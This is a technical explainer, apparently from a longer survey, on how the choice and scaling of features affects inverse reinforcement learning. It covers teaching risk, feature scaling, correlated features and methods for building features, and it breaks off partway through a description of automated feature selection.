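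D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector orthogonal to its kernel. The proof divides the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a hidden part, which lies in the kernel, and a visible part, which is orthogonal to it. The visible part has length at most δ/σ(A), because A multiplies its length by at least σ(A). The hidden part can be as long as D, but at most a fraction ρ of its length can contribute to the difference in reward. When A hides nothing, the second term disappears, and when A is the identity matrix, the theorem reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that policies with matching feature expectations earn matching rewards.

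The field with the third, dry path shows the effect of the hidden part. The courier averages 1.76 extra steps there, nearly always by taking the long path. A learner that only has to match that average could take the ten-step path on 18% of trips and the muddy short path on the other 82%. Its match on extra steps would be perfect, but it would slip on 16.5% of trips instead of 2.4%, and its average penalty would be about 5.06 instead of 2.24.

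On the original field, the same learner has the same risk of 0.999, but the gap is zero. With only two paths to choose from, it can match 1.76 extra steps only by taking the long path 88% of the time. The risk depends on which directions the learner can't observe, but not on whether any two policies differ in those directions while matching in the others. Theorem 1 therefore gives an upper limit on the harm, and the actual harm can be much smaller.

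### Why an optimal demonstration can mislead

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with five cells in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (before rescaling). An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at each step. The best policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, which gives a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step.

Suppose the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell has zero reward, so the entire reward is hidden and the teaching risk is 1. An expert that heads right passes through the middle at most once, exactly as often as the mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2. A learner that matches the expert on this one feature may end up with either policy, and the mirror-image policy averages a reward of −0.75 per step.

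If the expert instead demonstrates a worse policy, moving to the middle and then alternating between cells 3 and 4, it averages only 0.25. The learner can again mistake this policy for its mirror image, which alternates between cells 3 and 2, but that mistake lowers the average only to −0.25. Haug and colleagues conclude that the suboptimal policy is the better demonstration in the worst case. However, a learner that chose between the two candidates by tossing a coin would average zero after either demonstration, so the suboptimal one reduces the spread of results without changing the mean.

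In the follow-up paper *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) studied learners with their own preferences, which can represent biases, physical limits or a mismatched worldview. They found that experts who accounted for these preferences when choosing demonstrations taught significantly better than experts who demonstrated an optimal policy.

A hidden feature may also stop the learner from recognising good behaviour. Haug and colleagues show in Proposition 1 that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. In their argument, the feature expectations of all possible policies form a solid shape, and the best policy for a given weight vector is the point furthest in that vector's direction. If the surface is smooth, each point on it is the furthest point in only one direction. The learner can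 express only directions with no hidden component, so if w* has a hidden component, the learner's best point is never the true best point.

The proof assumes a smooth surface, but the shape for a decision process with finitely many states and actions has flat faces and corners, and a corner is the furthest point in a range of directions. (The all-zero reward is another exception.) The five cells are a counterexample. If the learner sees the last cell as well as the middle one, the hidden weights are −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the risk is √(1.5/2.5), or about 0.77. But a learner that assigns a positive reward to cell 5 and nothing to cell 3 still finds the truly optimal policy, because no other policy visits cell 5 as often. For the same reason, a learner that matches the expert's visits to cell 5 must copy the expert exactly, so the value gap is zero.

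A companion result, Theorem 2, shows that when the risk ρ is small, some reward that the learner can express makes the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. The bound on this policy's shortfall is proportional to ρ/√(1−ρ²), which goes to zero as ρ does and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

### How much harm the experiments found

Haug and colleagues tested how teaching risk relates to actual performance on grids of 20 by 20 cells, divided into 2-by-2 blocks. Each block had its own feature, for a total of 100 true features with random weights. They gave the learner five random worldviews of each dimension from 1 to 100 and had it match an optimal expert's feature expectations with a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. They scored each learner from 0 for the worst possible policy to 1 for the best.

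As the theorem suggests, performance varied less when the risk was lower. But learners often did well, with little variation, even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative in general".

Rough arithmetic suggests why. The squares of the 100 weights sum to 1, so a typical weight is about 0.1 in size. If the weights follow a bell curve, the best and worst blocks are worth about +0.25 and −0.25 per step, so one policy can fall short of another by at most about 0.5 per step in the long run. When there is little discounting, the feature expectations of two policies that settle in different blocks are √2 apart per step, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 1.4ρ per step, where ρ is the risk. The bound therefore rules out nothing once the risk exceeds about 0.35. A randomly oriented worldview has to cover about 88 of the 100 dimensions to bring the risk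 down that far.

A higher discount factor also made it easier for learners to perform well despite a high risk. Haug and colleagues explain that under heavy discounting an agent must reach good cells quickly, so it has to know where they are, whereas under light discounting it can do well by finding some good cell, even a distant one. This is consistent with the factor of 1/(1−γ) in the earlier bound, because the bound measures lost reward in absolute terms, while their score divides the loss by the range of possible values, which also grows as γ approaches 1.

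Missing features do less harm in these grids, though, because the random weights are spread over 100 blocks. The learner can miss many blocks and still find a decent place to stay. In a task where one hidden feature accounts for most of the penalty, as the mud does for the courier, the learner may have no comparable alternative.

### Choosing which feature to teach next

Demonstrations alone can't make up for something important missing from the learner's worldview, so Haug and colleagues let the expert add features to it. This could mean pointing out a quantity that a human learner had ignored, or installing a sensor in a car. The new feature becomes an extra row of A, which removes a direction from the kernel if the feature had a component hidden from the learner.

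If the expert could teach any feature whatsoever, it could teach w* itself and bring the risk to zero in one step, but that would amount to telling the learner the reward. Haug and colleagues assume instead a fixed list of teachable features, limited by what sensors can measure or what people can understand. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, repeats three steps:

1. Compute how much each feature on the list would reduce the teaching risk.
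2. Teach the feature that reduces it most.
3. Let the learner train a new policy to match the expert's feature expectations in its enlarged view.

When each teachable feature is one of the original ones, the algorithm picks the hidden feature with the largest weight, positive or negative. In the row of five cells, a learner that begins with only the middle cell would next learn about the two ends, in either order, and then cells 2 and 4. The risk would fall from 1 to 0.77, then 0.45, 0.32 and 0.

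Haug and colleagues tested TRGREEDY on 10 by 10 grids with a few highly rewarding blocks, a few obstacles with large penalties, and rewards near zero everywhere else. The learner began with a random five-dimensional view. In most of 100 runs, TRGREEDY first chose the feature for a rewarding block or an obstacle.

On the larger grids, the expert had 70 random features it could teach. TRGREEDY did significantly better than teaching features at random, but slightly worse than a method that simulates the learner's training with each candidate feature and picks the one with the best result. The simulation method takes far longer to run and requires the expert to know which algorithm the learner uses, whereas TRGREEDY needs only w* and the kernel of A. Even when the expert knows the algorithm, the simulation can mislead, because two policies that look identical to the learner can earn very different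 true rewards.

Because the method needs w*, it applies only to teaching in which the expert knows its own reward and the learner's blind spots but can't state the reward in terms the learner understands. A designer who turns to IRL because the reward is unknown can't compute the teaching risk. The designer also can't assume that the risk is small, because if A hides even one direction, a reward that lies entirely along that direction has a risk of 1. The designer has to look for other signs of a missing feature, such as demonstrations that no choice of weights can explain.

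## What happens when features are badly scaled or correlated

A learner can have every feature that the reward depends on and still go wrong if the designer measured the features in unhelpful units or if some features always vary together in the demonstrations.

The units of the features matter to any method that stops when the distance between two sets of feature expectations is small enough. The courier's designer counts extra steps and slips, so this distance gives a slip the same importance as a step, although the courier minds a slip twenty times as much. In the field with the third path, which is dry and ten steps longer than the short one, a learner could match the courier's average of 1.76 extra steps exactly while slipping on 12.4% of trips instead of 2.4%. The distance would be only 0.1, but the average penalty would rise from 2.24 to 4.24. If the designer had counted each slip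 as 20 units of mud, the distance for the same behaviour would be 2. A learner within 0.1 of the courier in those units would have an average penalty at most 0.14 higher than the courier's.

### A counterexample to the feature-matching guarantee

In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first appeared in 2007), Neu and Szepesvári use this problem to argue against Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that policies with nearly equal feature expectations earn nearly equal rewards. In their example, two features each have a weight of √2/2 on their true scales. The learner uses different scales, so we have to multiply its feature 1 by λ₁ and its feature 2 by λ₂ to convert them to the true scales.

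In the learner's units, the expert's feature expectations are 0 and φ₂, and the learner's are −ε and φ₂. The distance between them is ε, so the match looks nearly perfect. On the true scales, the two policies earn

expert: (√2/2) × λ₂φ₂

learner: (√2/2) × (λ₂φ₂ − λ₁ε)

and dividing one by the other gives

learner's reward ÷ expert's reward = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂) × (ε/φ₂)

(The printed argument sets the learner's expectation for feature 2 to 0, which must be a misprint. The algebra works only if it equals the expert's, and otherwise the two policies would be more than ε apart.)

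With ε = 0.01 and φ₂ = 1, the learner earns 99% of the expert's reward if the scales are right. If λ₁ is 100 times λ₂, it earns nothing. If λ₁ is 1,000 times λ₂, it loses nine units of reward for every unit the expert earns.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee can hold even when the learner's scales differ from the true ones, so Neu and Szepesvári slightly overstate the problem when they conclude that the scales must match. The guarantee assumes that the absolute values of the true weights, in the learner's units, sum to at most 1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.001, which satisfy this assumption, the expert earns about 0.0007 and the learner falls short by about 0.007, which is within the guaranteed limit of ε = 0.01. The guarantee holds but is useless here, because the permitted loss is 14 times the expert's entire reward. To limit the loss to 10% of that reward, ε would have to be 0.0001. The number of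 demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with 1/ε², so this would take 10,000 times as many.

The argument is a counterexample to one guarantee, if that guarantee is read as a claim about relative performance. It shows that the guarantee allows the bad policy, not that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would return it. Arora and Doshi go further and write that this work proves that the accuracy of IRL is closely tied to the scaling of the features, but this isn't true of some methods. For example, a learner that picks the weights under which the demonstrations are most probable can compensate for a feature that is 20 times too large by making its weight 20 times smaller, without changing its predictions.

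Even then, the units can affect which reward the learner finds. Multiplying a feature by λ multiplies its gradient by λ, and each unit of weight then adds λ times as much reward, so an update changes the reward per original unit λ² times as fast. This is why the loop found such strange weights for the courier. It started from zero, and the two paths differ by 2 steps but only 0.2 slips, so nearly all the adjustment went to the weight on steps, and the loop stopped at +0.99 per step and −0.10 per slip. If slips are measured in units of mud, with 20 units per slip, the same loop stops at +0.20 per step and −8 per slip. Both answers are wrong, even though both predict the long path 88% of the time.

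### Natural gradients

Neu and Szepesvári's own method compares policies directly instead of comparing feature expectations. For the current weights, it solves the decision process and turns the resulting values into a Boltzmann policy π. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between this policy and the expert's, with each state s weighted by the share of time μ_E(s) that the expert spends there:

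J(π) = Σ μ_E(s) × (π(a | s) − π_E(a | s))²

To calculate how a change in the weights affects J, the method needs the derivative of each action's value with respect to each weight. Neu and Szepesvári prove that this derivative exists for almost all weights and show how to compute it. When the reward is linear, the derivative is the discounted total of the corresponding feature from taking the action and then acting optimally, so the learner can compute it by treating the feature as a reward.

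An ordinary gradient gives the direction in which J falls fastest for a given change in the weights, and the size of that change depends on the units. The natural gradient gives the direction in which J falls fastest for a given change in the policy. If h′ is the table of derivatives of every action probability with respect to every weight, the update is

change in w ∝ −G† ∇J,  where G = h′ᵀh′

G converts a change in the weights into the squared size of the resulting change in the policy. G† is its generalised inverse, which also works when some changes in the weights have no effect on the policy. If there is only one feature and the designer multiplies it by λ, the gradient ∇J is multiplied by λ and G by λ², so the update is divided by λ. The larger feature offsets the smaller update, so the policy changes as it would have in the old units. The same holds for any smooth, reversible change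 of parameters, including one that mixes features, although the match is exact only for infinitely small steps.

Natural gradients make the learned behaviour independent of the units, but they don't resolve the ambiguity in the reward. On the courier's original field, a natural gradient that starts from zero stops at +0.99 and −0.10, as the plain gradient does.

Neu and Szepesvári tested their method on grids of 10 by 10 cells, where each move succeeded 70% of the time and the reward was a random combination of five features. The learner saw ten trajectories of 100 steps each from an optimal expert. In one variant, they mixed the features with a random matrix, which leaves the true reward expressible. In another, they added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so that the features could express the reward only roughly. They compared natural gradients with plain gradients,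 with RPROP (a standard method that adapts the step size for each weight), and with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm. The mean errors were:

| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.070 |
| Noisy | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.138 | 0.247 |

The errors are values of J. If both policies are deterministic, J is twice the share of the expert's time spent in states where they choose different actions. An error of 0.247 then means they differ about 12% of the time, and 0.016 means less than 1%.

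Plain gradients did best on the original features and lost their advantage once the features changed, as the theory predicts. The evidence against max-margin is weaker, because its error rose only from 0.047 to 0.070 when the features were mixed, and the standard deviation on the original features was 0.148. The error measure, J, is also what the gradient methods minimise, whereas max-margin is designed to match feature expectations. A policy can often disagree with the expert and still lose little reward, but the table doesn't report the value gap. Neu and Szepesvári did give max-margin an advantage, though, by reporting the best policy it found in 100 iterations. RPROP did nearly as well as natural gradients on the noisy features, so much of the benefit may come from using different step sizes for different weights.

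They also tried a sailing problem with six features, on a lake of only 4 by 4 points. The true weight for sailing into the wind was −100,000, and the other weights lay between −1 and −4. Natural gradients again disagreed with the expert in fewer states than max-margin did.

### Features that occur together

Suppose a wall runs along the courier's long path and the designer adds a feature for walking beside it. The courier doesn't care about the wall. But every trip that avoids the mud also passes the wall, so the demonstrations can't show which of the two attracts the courier. Even a learner that knows the true step weight of −1 can establish only that

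(wall weight) − 0.2 × (mud weight) = 4

The true weights are 0 for the wall and −20 for a slip. A plain gradient method that starts from zero converges to +3.85 for the wall and −0.77 for a slip. Choosing the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, a common way to favour simple rewards, does even worse, giving +4 for the wall and 0 for a slip. All these rewards predict the courier's behaviour on this field perfectly.

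The choice starts to matter when the correlation between the features changes. On a field where the wall runs along the muddy path instead, a learner with weights of +3.85 for the wall and −0.77 for mud takes the muddy path nearly every time and loses 2 units of reward per trip compared with the best policy. The result also depends on the units. With 20 units of mud per slip, the gradient settles on +0.24 for the wall and −18.8 for a slip, and the learner correctly keeps to the dry path. But a designer who chose those units would have supplied the ratio of 20 that the learner was supposed to discover.

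Features are rarely correlated this perfectly, but weaker correlations can also mislead a learner. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their learners received preferences between pairs of recorded trajectories instead of demonstrations. The preference model applies Boltzmann choice to the total reward of each trajectory. For each task, a program generated 52,326 preferences from a known reward, and a neural network learned a reward from them.

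| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The accuracy figures come from trajectories outside the training data, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the effort used and the distance between the fingertip and the target. Those features account for 5 of the network's 13 inputs, and the other 8 are distractors, such as joint angles and the arm's rotation speed. In the training data, fast rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned to reward speed a little. This hardly affected its predictions about recorded trajectories. But a robot that maximised the learned reward folded its arm and spun far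 faster than in most of the training data. The learned reward gave this behaviour a score of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward.

Removing the distractors greatly improved performance on the reaching task, and performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues left more of them in. Removing distractors didn't help on the feeding task, because the network misread a feature that does matter. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the network couldn't distinguish the distance to the mouth from the signed difference in position. It learned the signed version, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one in the mouth.

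Increasing the number of preferences of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching. Comparing the learned reward with the true one on the training data can also be misleading. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the training data than one learned from noiseless preferences (an EPIC distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that the robot went on to visit (0.164 against 0.130).

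To distinguish correlated features, the learner needs data in which they vary separately. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot arm had to learn a feature related to a laptop that stood near a cup. When people corrected only the arm's movements, none of the models identified the laptop as the relevant object, and all of them assigned high values to the area around both objects. After someone moved the laptop away, one of the models learned a feature similar to the true one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar effect in a robot that copied actions without inferring a reward. It had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, and each way had appeared more often with a particular background colour in the demonstrations. The robot succeeded 44% of the time when the background colour was associated with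 the wrong way, and 84% after the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations.

Another option is to tell the learner which features matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) taught a robot arm how people wanted it to hand over a mug, using demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model read each instruction and marked which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant. During training, the method penalised any reward that changed when a number marked irrelevant was changed at random. On average, it needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a method that used the instruction only as an extra input. On a real robot, it reduced the true reward lost by 45%, or by 59% with perfectly accurate marks. Deleting the inputs marked irrelevant worked poorly with the language model's marks, probably because the learner could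 not recover from a wrong one.

### How error grows with the number of features

A designer who is unsure what matters may want to supply a long list of features. Ziebart and colleagues describe how the number of features, k, affects the error in estimating the expert's feature expectations from a limited number of demonstrations. Their paper includes a logarithm of k, which comes from a standard argument that doesn't involve entropy. Arora and Doshi instead attribute the logarithm to maximum entropy. They write that for linear rewards with bounded features, the bound on the error grows linearly with k, citing Ziebart and colleagues, and that methods based on maximum entropy reduce this to O(log k).

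Abbeel and Ng's proof contains the same argument. Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1, and multiply the feature expectations by 1−γ so that they do too. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of m bounded samples is likely to stray from the truth. For a single feature, the probability of an error above τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). The probability that at least one of k features has such an error is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

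m = ln(2k/δ) / (2τ²)

The number of demonstrations therefore grows only with the logarithm of k, whatever model of the expert the learner uses.

Abbeel and Ng's published bound is k times larger because they next convert the largest error in any one feature into a straight-line distance, which can be √k times as large. To compensate, they divide τ by √k, which multiplies m by k. The conversion isn't necessary for this part of the error. They already assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, so the error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any feature expectation. Syed and Schapire's game-based method, which doesn't use a maximum-entropy model of the expert, needs a number of demonstrations that grows only with ln k, and they believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Giving every cell of Abbeel and Ng's grid its own feature multiplies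 the published bound by more than 400 but raises the logarithmic one by only about 70%.

Syed and Schapire's method also needs only O(ln k) iterations, compared with O(k ln k) for Abbeel and Ng's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) attributes this improvement to how the method measures distances between weight vectors. So Arora and Doshi's contrast between entropy-based methods and the rest doesn't hold for either demonstrations or iterations.

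The logarithm depends on the scaling assumptions. If each of the k weights could be as large as 1, instead of their total being limited to 1, small errors in every feature could add up and the loss could again grow in proportion to k. If a feature ranged from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 1, estimating it to the same absolute accuracy would take a million times as many demonstrations.

The bound also applies to feature expectations, not weights, so even unlimited trips past the wall wouldn't show how much weight belongs to the wall and how much to the mud. Irrelevant features can increase the number of demonstrations needed, even when the only aim is to perform as well as the expert. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, only about one block in ten carried any reward, and the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which blocks those were.

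## Building features from data

A designer may know what an expert might care about without knowing how those things combine. Suppose the courier carries eggs on half of all trips and minds slipping only on those trips. The penalty is 20 for a slip with eggs and still 1 for each extra step. The courier then takes the long path on 88% of trips with eggs and 12% of trips without them.

A learner with separate features for steps, slips and eggs can't represent this. The courier carries the eggs whichever path it takes, so the weight on the egg feature doesn't affect the choice, and the learner has to predict the same behaviour with or without eggs. Given the true step weight, it infers a weight of −10 per slip and predicts that the courier takes each path half the time. Its predicted average steps and slips match the courier's exactly, but a learner that behaved this way would have an average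 penalty of 2 per trip instead of 1.24.

The missing feature is "slipping while carrying eggs". Since about 2007, researchers have developed methods that build such features from simpler ones, replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, or pick features from a long list that a program generates.

### Combining simple features

MMPBoost, an early method of this kind, first learns a linear reward from the features it has. It then adjusts this reward to favour departures from the demonstrations and finds the best path under the adjusted reward. Next, it trains a classifier to distinguish the states on that path from the states on the expert's paths. The classifier's output becomes a new feature, and the process repeats.

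FIRL, which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) introduced in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a large collection of simple "component" features and joins the relevant ones with "and". It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of features.
2. Find a reward for every state that makes the demonstrated actions optimal and is as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features.
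3. Fit a regression tree to this reward. Each branch of the tree tests one component, and each leaf assigns a single reward to all the states that reach it. Keep the tree as small as possible while its rewards remain consistent with the demonstrations.
4. Make each leaf a new feature, which is true when a state passes all the tests on the way to that leaf. Go back to step 2 with these features.

FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so suppose the courier always takes the long path when carrying eggs and the short path otherwise. If the components are "in mud" and "carrying eggs", a tree with three leaves is enough: dry, muddy without eggs, and muddy with eggs. If the penalty per step is known and the dry leaf has zero reward, the demonstrations are optimal whenever the mud penalty is at most 10 without eggs and at least 10 with them.

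Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with MMPBoost and with linear methods on a simulated three-lane highway, where a "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane:

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, starting from one relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
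| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Linear maximum-margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |

Boosting barely changed the result of the linear method it builds on. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which MMPBoost cannot discard. When they started it from a single relevant feature, it matched the expert's average speed but sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing this expert avoided. Its share of mispredicted actions was only slightly higher than FIRL's, so that measure is a poor test of whether a method has found the rule.

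The features that FIRL builds can transfer a reward to any new environment where their components have meaning, but someone has to supply those components. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) adds that FIRL isn't suitable for continuous states and works only if logical conjunctions can express the reward.

### A prior over combinations

*Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also builds conjunctions, but it puts a probability distribution over the features themselves. For each composite feature, the method infers which of the supplied "atomic" features to include, whether to negate each one, and what weight to give the composite.

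The number of composites is also unknown, so the method uses a prior called the Indian buffet process, in which diners (atomic features) choose dishes (composites) from an endless buffet. The m-th diner takes each previously tried dish with probability equal to the number of earlier diners who took it divided by m, then tries α/m new dishes on average. With 128 atomic features, the expected number of composites is about 5.4α, and doubling the number of atomic features adds only about 0.7α. The method combines this prior with a Boltzmann model of the expert and samples features and weights that explain the demonstrations.

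One test used Objectworld, a 32-by-32 grid of cells with coloured objects scattered over it. In Choi and Kim's version, a cell near both colour 1 and colour 2 has a reward of 1, a cell near colour 1 alone has −2, and every other cell has 0. No weighted sum of "near colour 1" and "near colour 2" gives these values. To match the first two rewards, "near colour 1" would need a weight of −2 and "near colour 2" a weight of 3, but then a cell near colour 2 alone would get 3 instead of 0.

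The method found four composite features, while FIRL needed 21, and the method's policies lost less reward than FIRL's. One reason is that each state reaches only one leaf of FIRL's tree, so FIRL can't add up several features in the same state. But two of the four features involved the distance to colour 3, which had no effect on the true reward. Measured relative to cells with no reward, the inferred penalty was about 2.2 times the bonus near colour 3 and 1.3 times the bonus further away. The true ratio was 2 everywhere.

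Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis, using atomic features such as road type, speed limit and turn angle. Their method predicted 48.7% of the distance correctly, compared with 42.8% for maximum entropy IRL and 32.9% for the shortest path. Bayesian IRL with only the atomic features reached 46.9%, so the new features accounted for less than half of the gain. Six of the nine features that the full method reported were single atomic features or their negations.

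### Nonlinear functions of given features

A learner can also drop the weighted sum and assume only that similar states have similar rewards. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) express this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any demonstrations, the learner assumes that the rewards of two states with features x and y have the covariance

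k(x, y) = β exp( −½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − yₖ)² )

The number λₖ is the relevance weight of feature k. If it is zero, the feature has no effect on the reward, and if it is large, a small change in the feature can change the reward a lot. Features can also interact. If mud and eggs both have high relevance, a muddy state with eggs can have a very different reward from the same state without them.

The method, GPIRL, searches for the rewards and relevance weights that maximise

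log P(demonstrations | rewards) + log P(rewards, λ, β)

The first term uses the maximum entropy model of a noisy expert. The second favours simple functions and includes a penalty that pushes relevance weights towards zero. Computation grows with the cube of the number of states that define the function, so GPIRL uses the states on the demonstrated paths plus some random ones and interpolates the rest. The search can get stuck in a poor solution, and the more elaborate version needed random restarts.

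Levine and colleagues introduced Objectworld to test GPIRL. Each object in their version had an inner and an outer colour, and only two of the outer colours affected the reward. GPIRL's rewards led to policies as good as those from the true reward once it had at least 16 demonstrations of eight steps each, or 128 observed actions on a grid of 1,024 cells. Linear maximum entropy IRL never matched this performance, even with a prior that favoured sparse weights. With 32 demonstrations, GPIRL maintained its performance as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12, which increased the number of yes/no features from 128 to 768.

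FIRL did worse than GPIRL here, probably because the demonstrations were noisy. FIRL treats every demonstrated action as optimal, so it built an overly complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

On a highway where the expert slowed down near police cars, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods when tested with yes/no features on the road it had learned from, but much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that fitted the original road without depending on the right features. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and that they would expect GPIRL and linear methods to perform similarly if someone already knew features that made the reward linear.

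The assumption that similar states have similar rewards can be wrong. In a test called Binary World, each cell is red or blue, and the reward depends on the colours in the surrounding 3 by 3 block: 1 for exactly four blue cells, −1 for exactly five, and 0 otherwise. Changing one cell from red to blue can therefore turn the best reward into the worst. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) put a second Gaussian process in front of the first, so that the learner can rearrange the states before it applies the similarity assumption. States with equal rewards formed clear clusters in the new arrangement. Both methods did well on the original grid, but the deeper one did much better on new grids. The deeper method still needed the colours of the nine cells as input.

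### Neural networks

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network. The learning loop stays almost the same: the network computes a reward for every state, the learner solves the decision process, and the difference between the expert's visits and the predicted visits becomes the error signal. For network parameters θ, the gradient is

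Σ (expert's visits to s − predicted visits to s) × ∂r(s)/∂θ

If the reward is linear, the last factor is the feature vector, and the sum is the difference in feature expectations. If the reward is a neural network, the learner computes the last factor by backpropagation.

The network can take hand-made features as input, but Wulfmeier and colleagues also used convolutions, which compute each cell's reward from a patch of the raw map around it, so the designer doesn't have to calculate features such as the distance to the nearest object. The method performed about as well as the best existing ones on standard tests, and better on a test where the reward varied sharply between similar states. It requires a map on a regular grid and still requires the transition function.

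Solving the whole decision process on every pass is impractical for a robot with many joints. The difficulty lies in the normalising constant Z, which adds up the exponential of the reward over all possible trajectories. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) estimates it from a sample of N trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/N) Σ exp(R(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)

Here q(τⱼ) is the probability that the current policy generates trajectory τⱼ. Dividing by it corrects for trajectories that the policy produces too often. The method alternates between updating the reward network and improving the policy, so that the samples come from the high-reward trajectories that contribute most to the sum. The designer doesn't have to write down the dynamics or the features, but needs a robot or simulator to run the policy on and must choose which measurements go into the network.

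### Pretrained representations

By 2026, many robotics researchers no longer learned visual features from demonstrations alone. They started with an encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of other images to turn an image into a list of numbers. *Dream2Reward* (2026) uses a frozen encoder, which doesn't change during training, and trains a reward model on top of it from videos of people and robots performing tasks. The encoder turns each 256-by-256-pixel frame into 262,144 numbers, more than the 196,608 colour values in the frame itself, so it reorganises the image without reducing the number of values that the reward might depend on.

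*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) reuses the encoder inside a robot's existing policy and derives rewards from the final states of successful demonstrations. It builds on earlier methods such as VIP, which learns a representation in which the distance to an image of the goal can serve as a reward. These methods aren't quite IRL. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) explains that IRL infers rewards that explain the demonstrated behaviour, while visual reward models directly score how far a task has progressed. Such a score could rise as the courier approached the goal without reflecting how much the courier minds mud.

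Some researchers combine IRL with learned representations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) taught a real robot to push a block from video alone. The reward network received only the part of the learned representation that came from an external camera, because the demonstrations contained only external camera footage. The designers still chose which part of the representation the reward could depend on.

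The choice of encoder also matters. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents under changes in the appearance of their surroundings. At the first level of change, an agent without a pretrained encoder succeeded 52% of the time. An agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded 72% of the time, but agents with two other frozen encoders reached at most 47% and 35%. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) found that freezing a pretrained encoder cut average success on a set of robot tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, slightly below the 78.1% for an encoder trained from scratch. The frozen encoder had kept much less of the detail needed to choose actions.

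Both experiments trained policies directly, so they show only that an encoder can discard information a task requires. Freezing can help when learning a reward from very little data. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the learner first learned features and then inferred a reward from questions about which behaviour a person preferred. Freezing the features made the reward more accurate, especially when there were few questions. However, those features were designed for reward learning, unlike those of a general image encoder.

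### Selecting from a long list

A program can also generate a long list of candidate features and keep the useful ones. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with the variables that describe the state, such as positions and speeds, and adds every square and every product of two different variables. With d state variables, this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates.

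Polynomials have a useful property. If the learner matches the expert's average of every variable and every product of two variables, it also matches the means and covariances of the expert's states, because

cov(s) = E[s sᵀ] − E[s] E[s]ᵀ

Matching means and covariances doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, since two distributions can share both and still differ in shape. It also doesn't guarantee that polynomials can express the true reward.

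To choose among the candidates, Baimukashev and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which the log-probability of a trajectory equals its reward minus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore help predict which trajectories are probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations, by placing a smooth bump on every recorded state and adding the bumps up.
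2. Multiply the probabilities of the states in each trajectory to get a rough probability for the whole trajectory.
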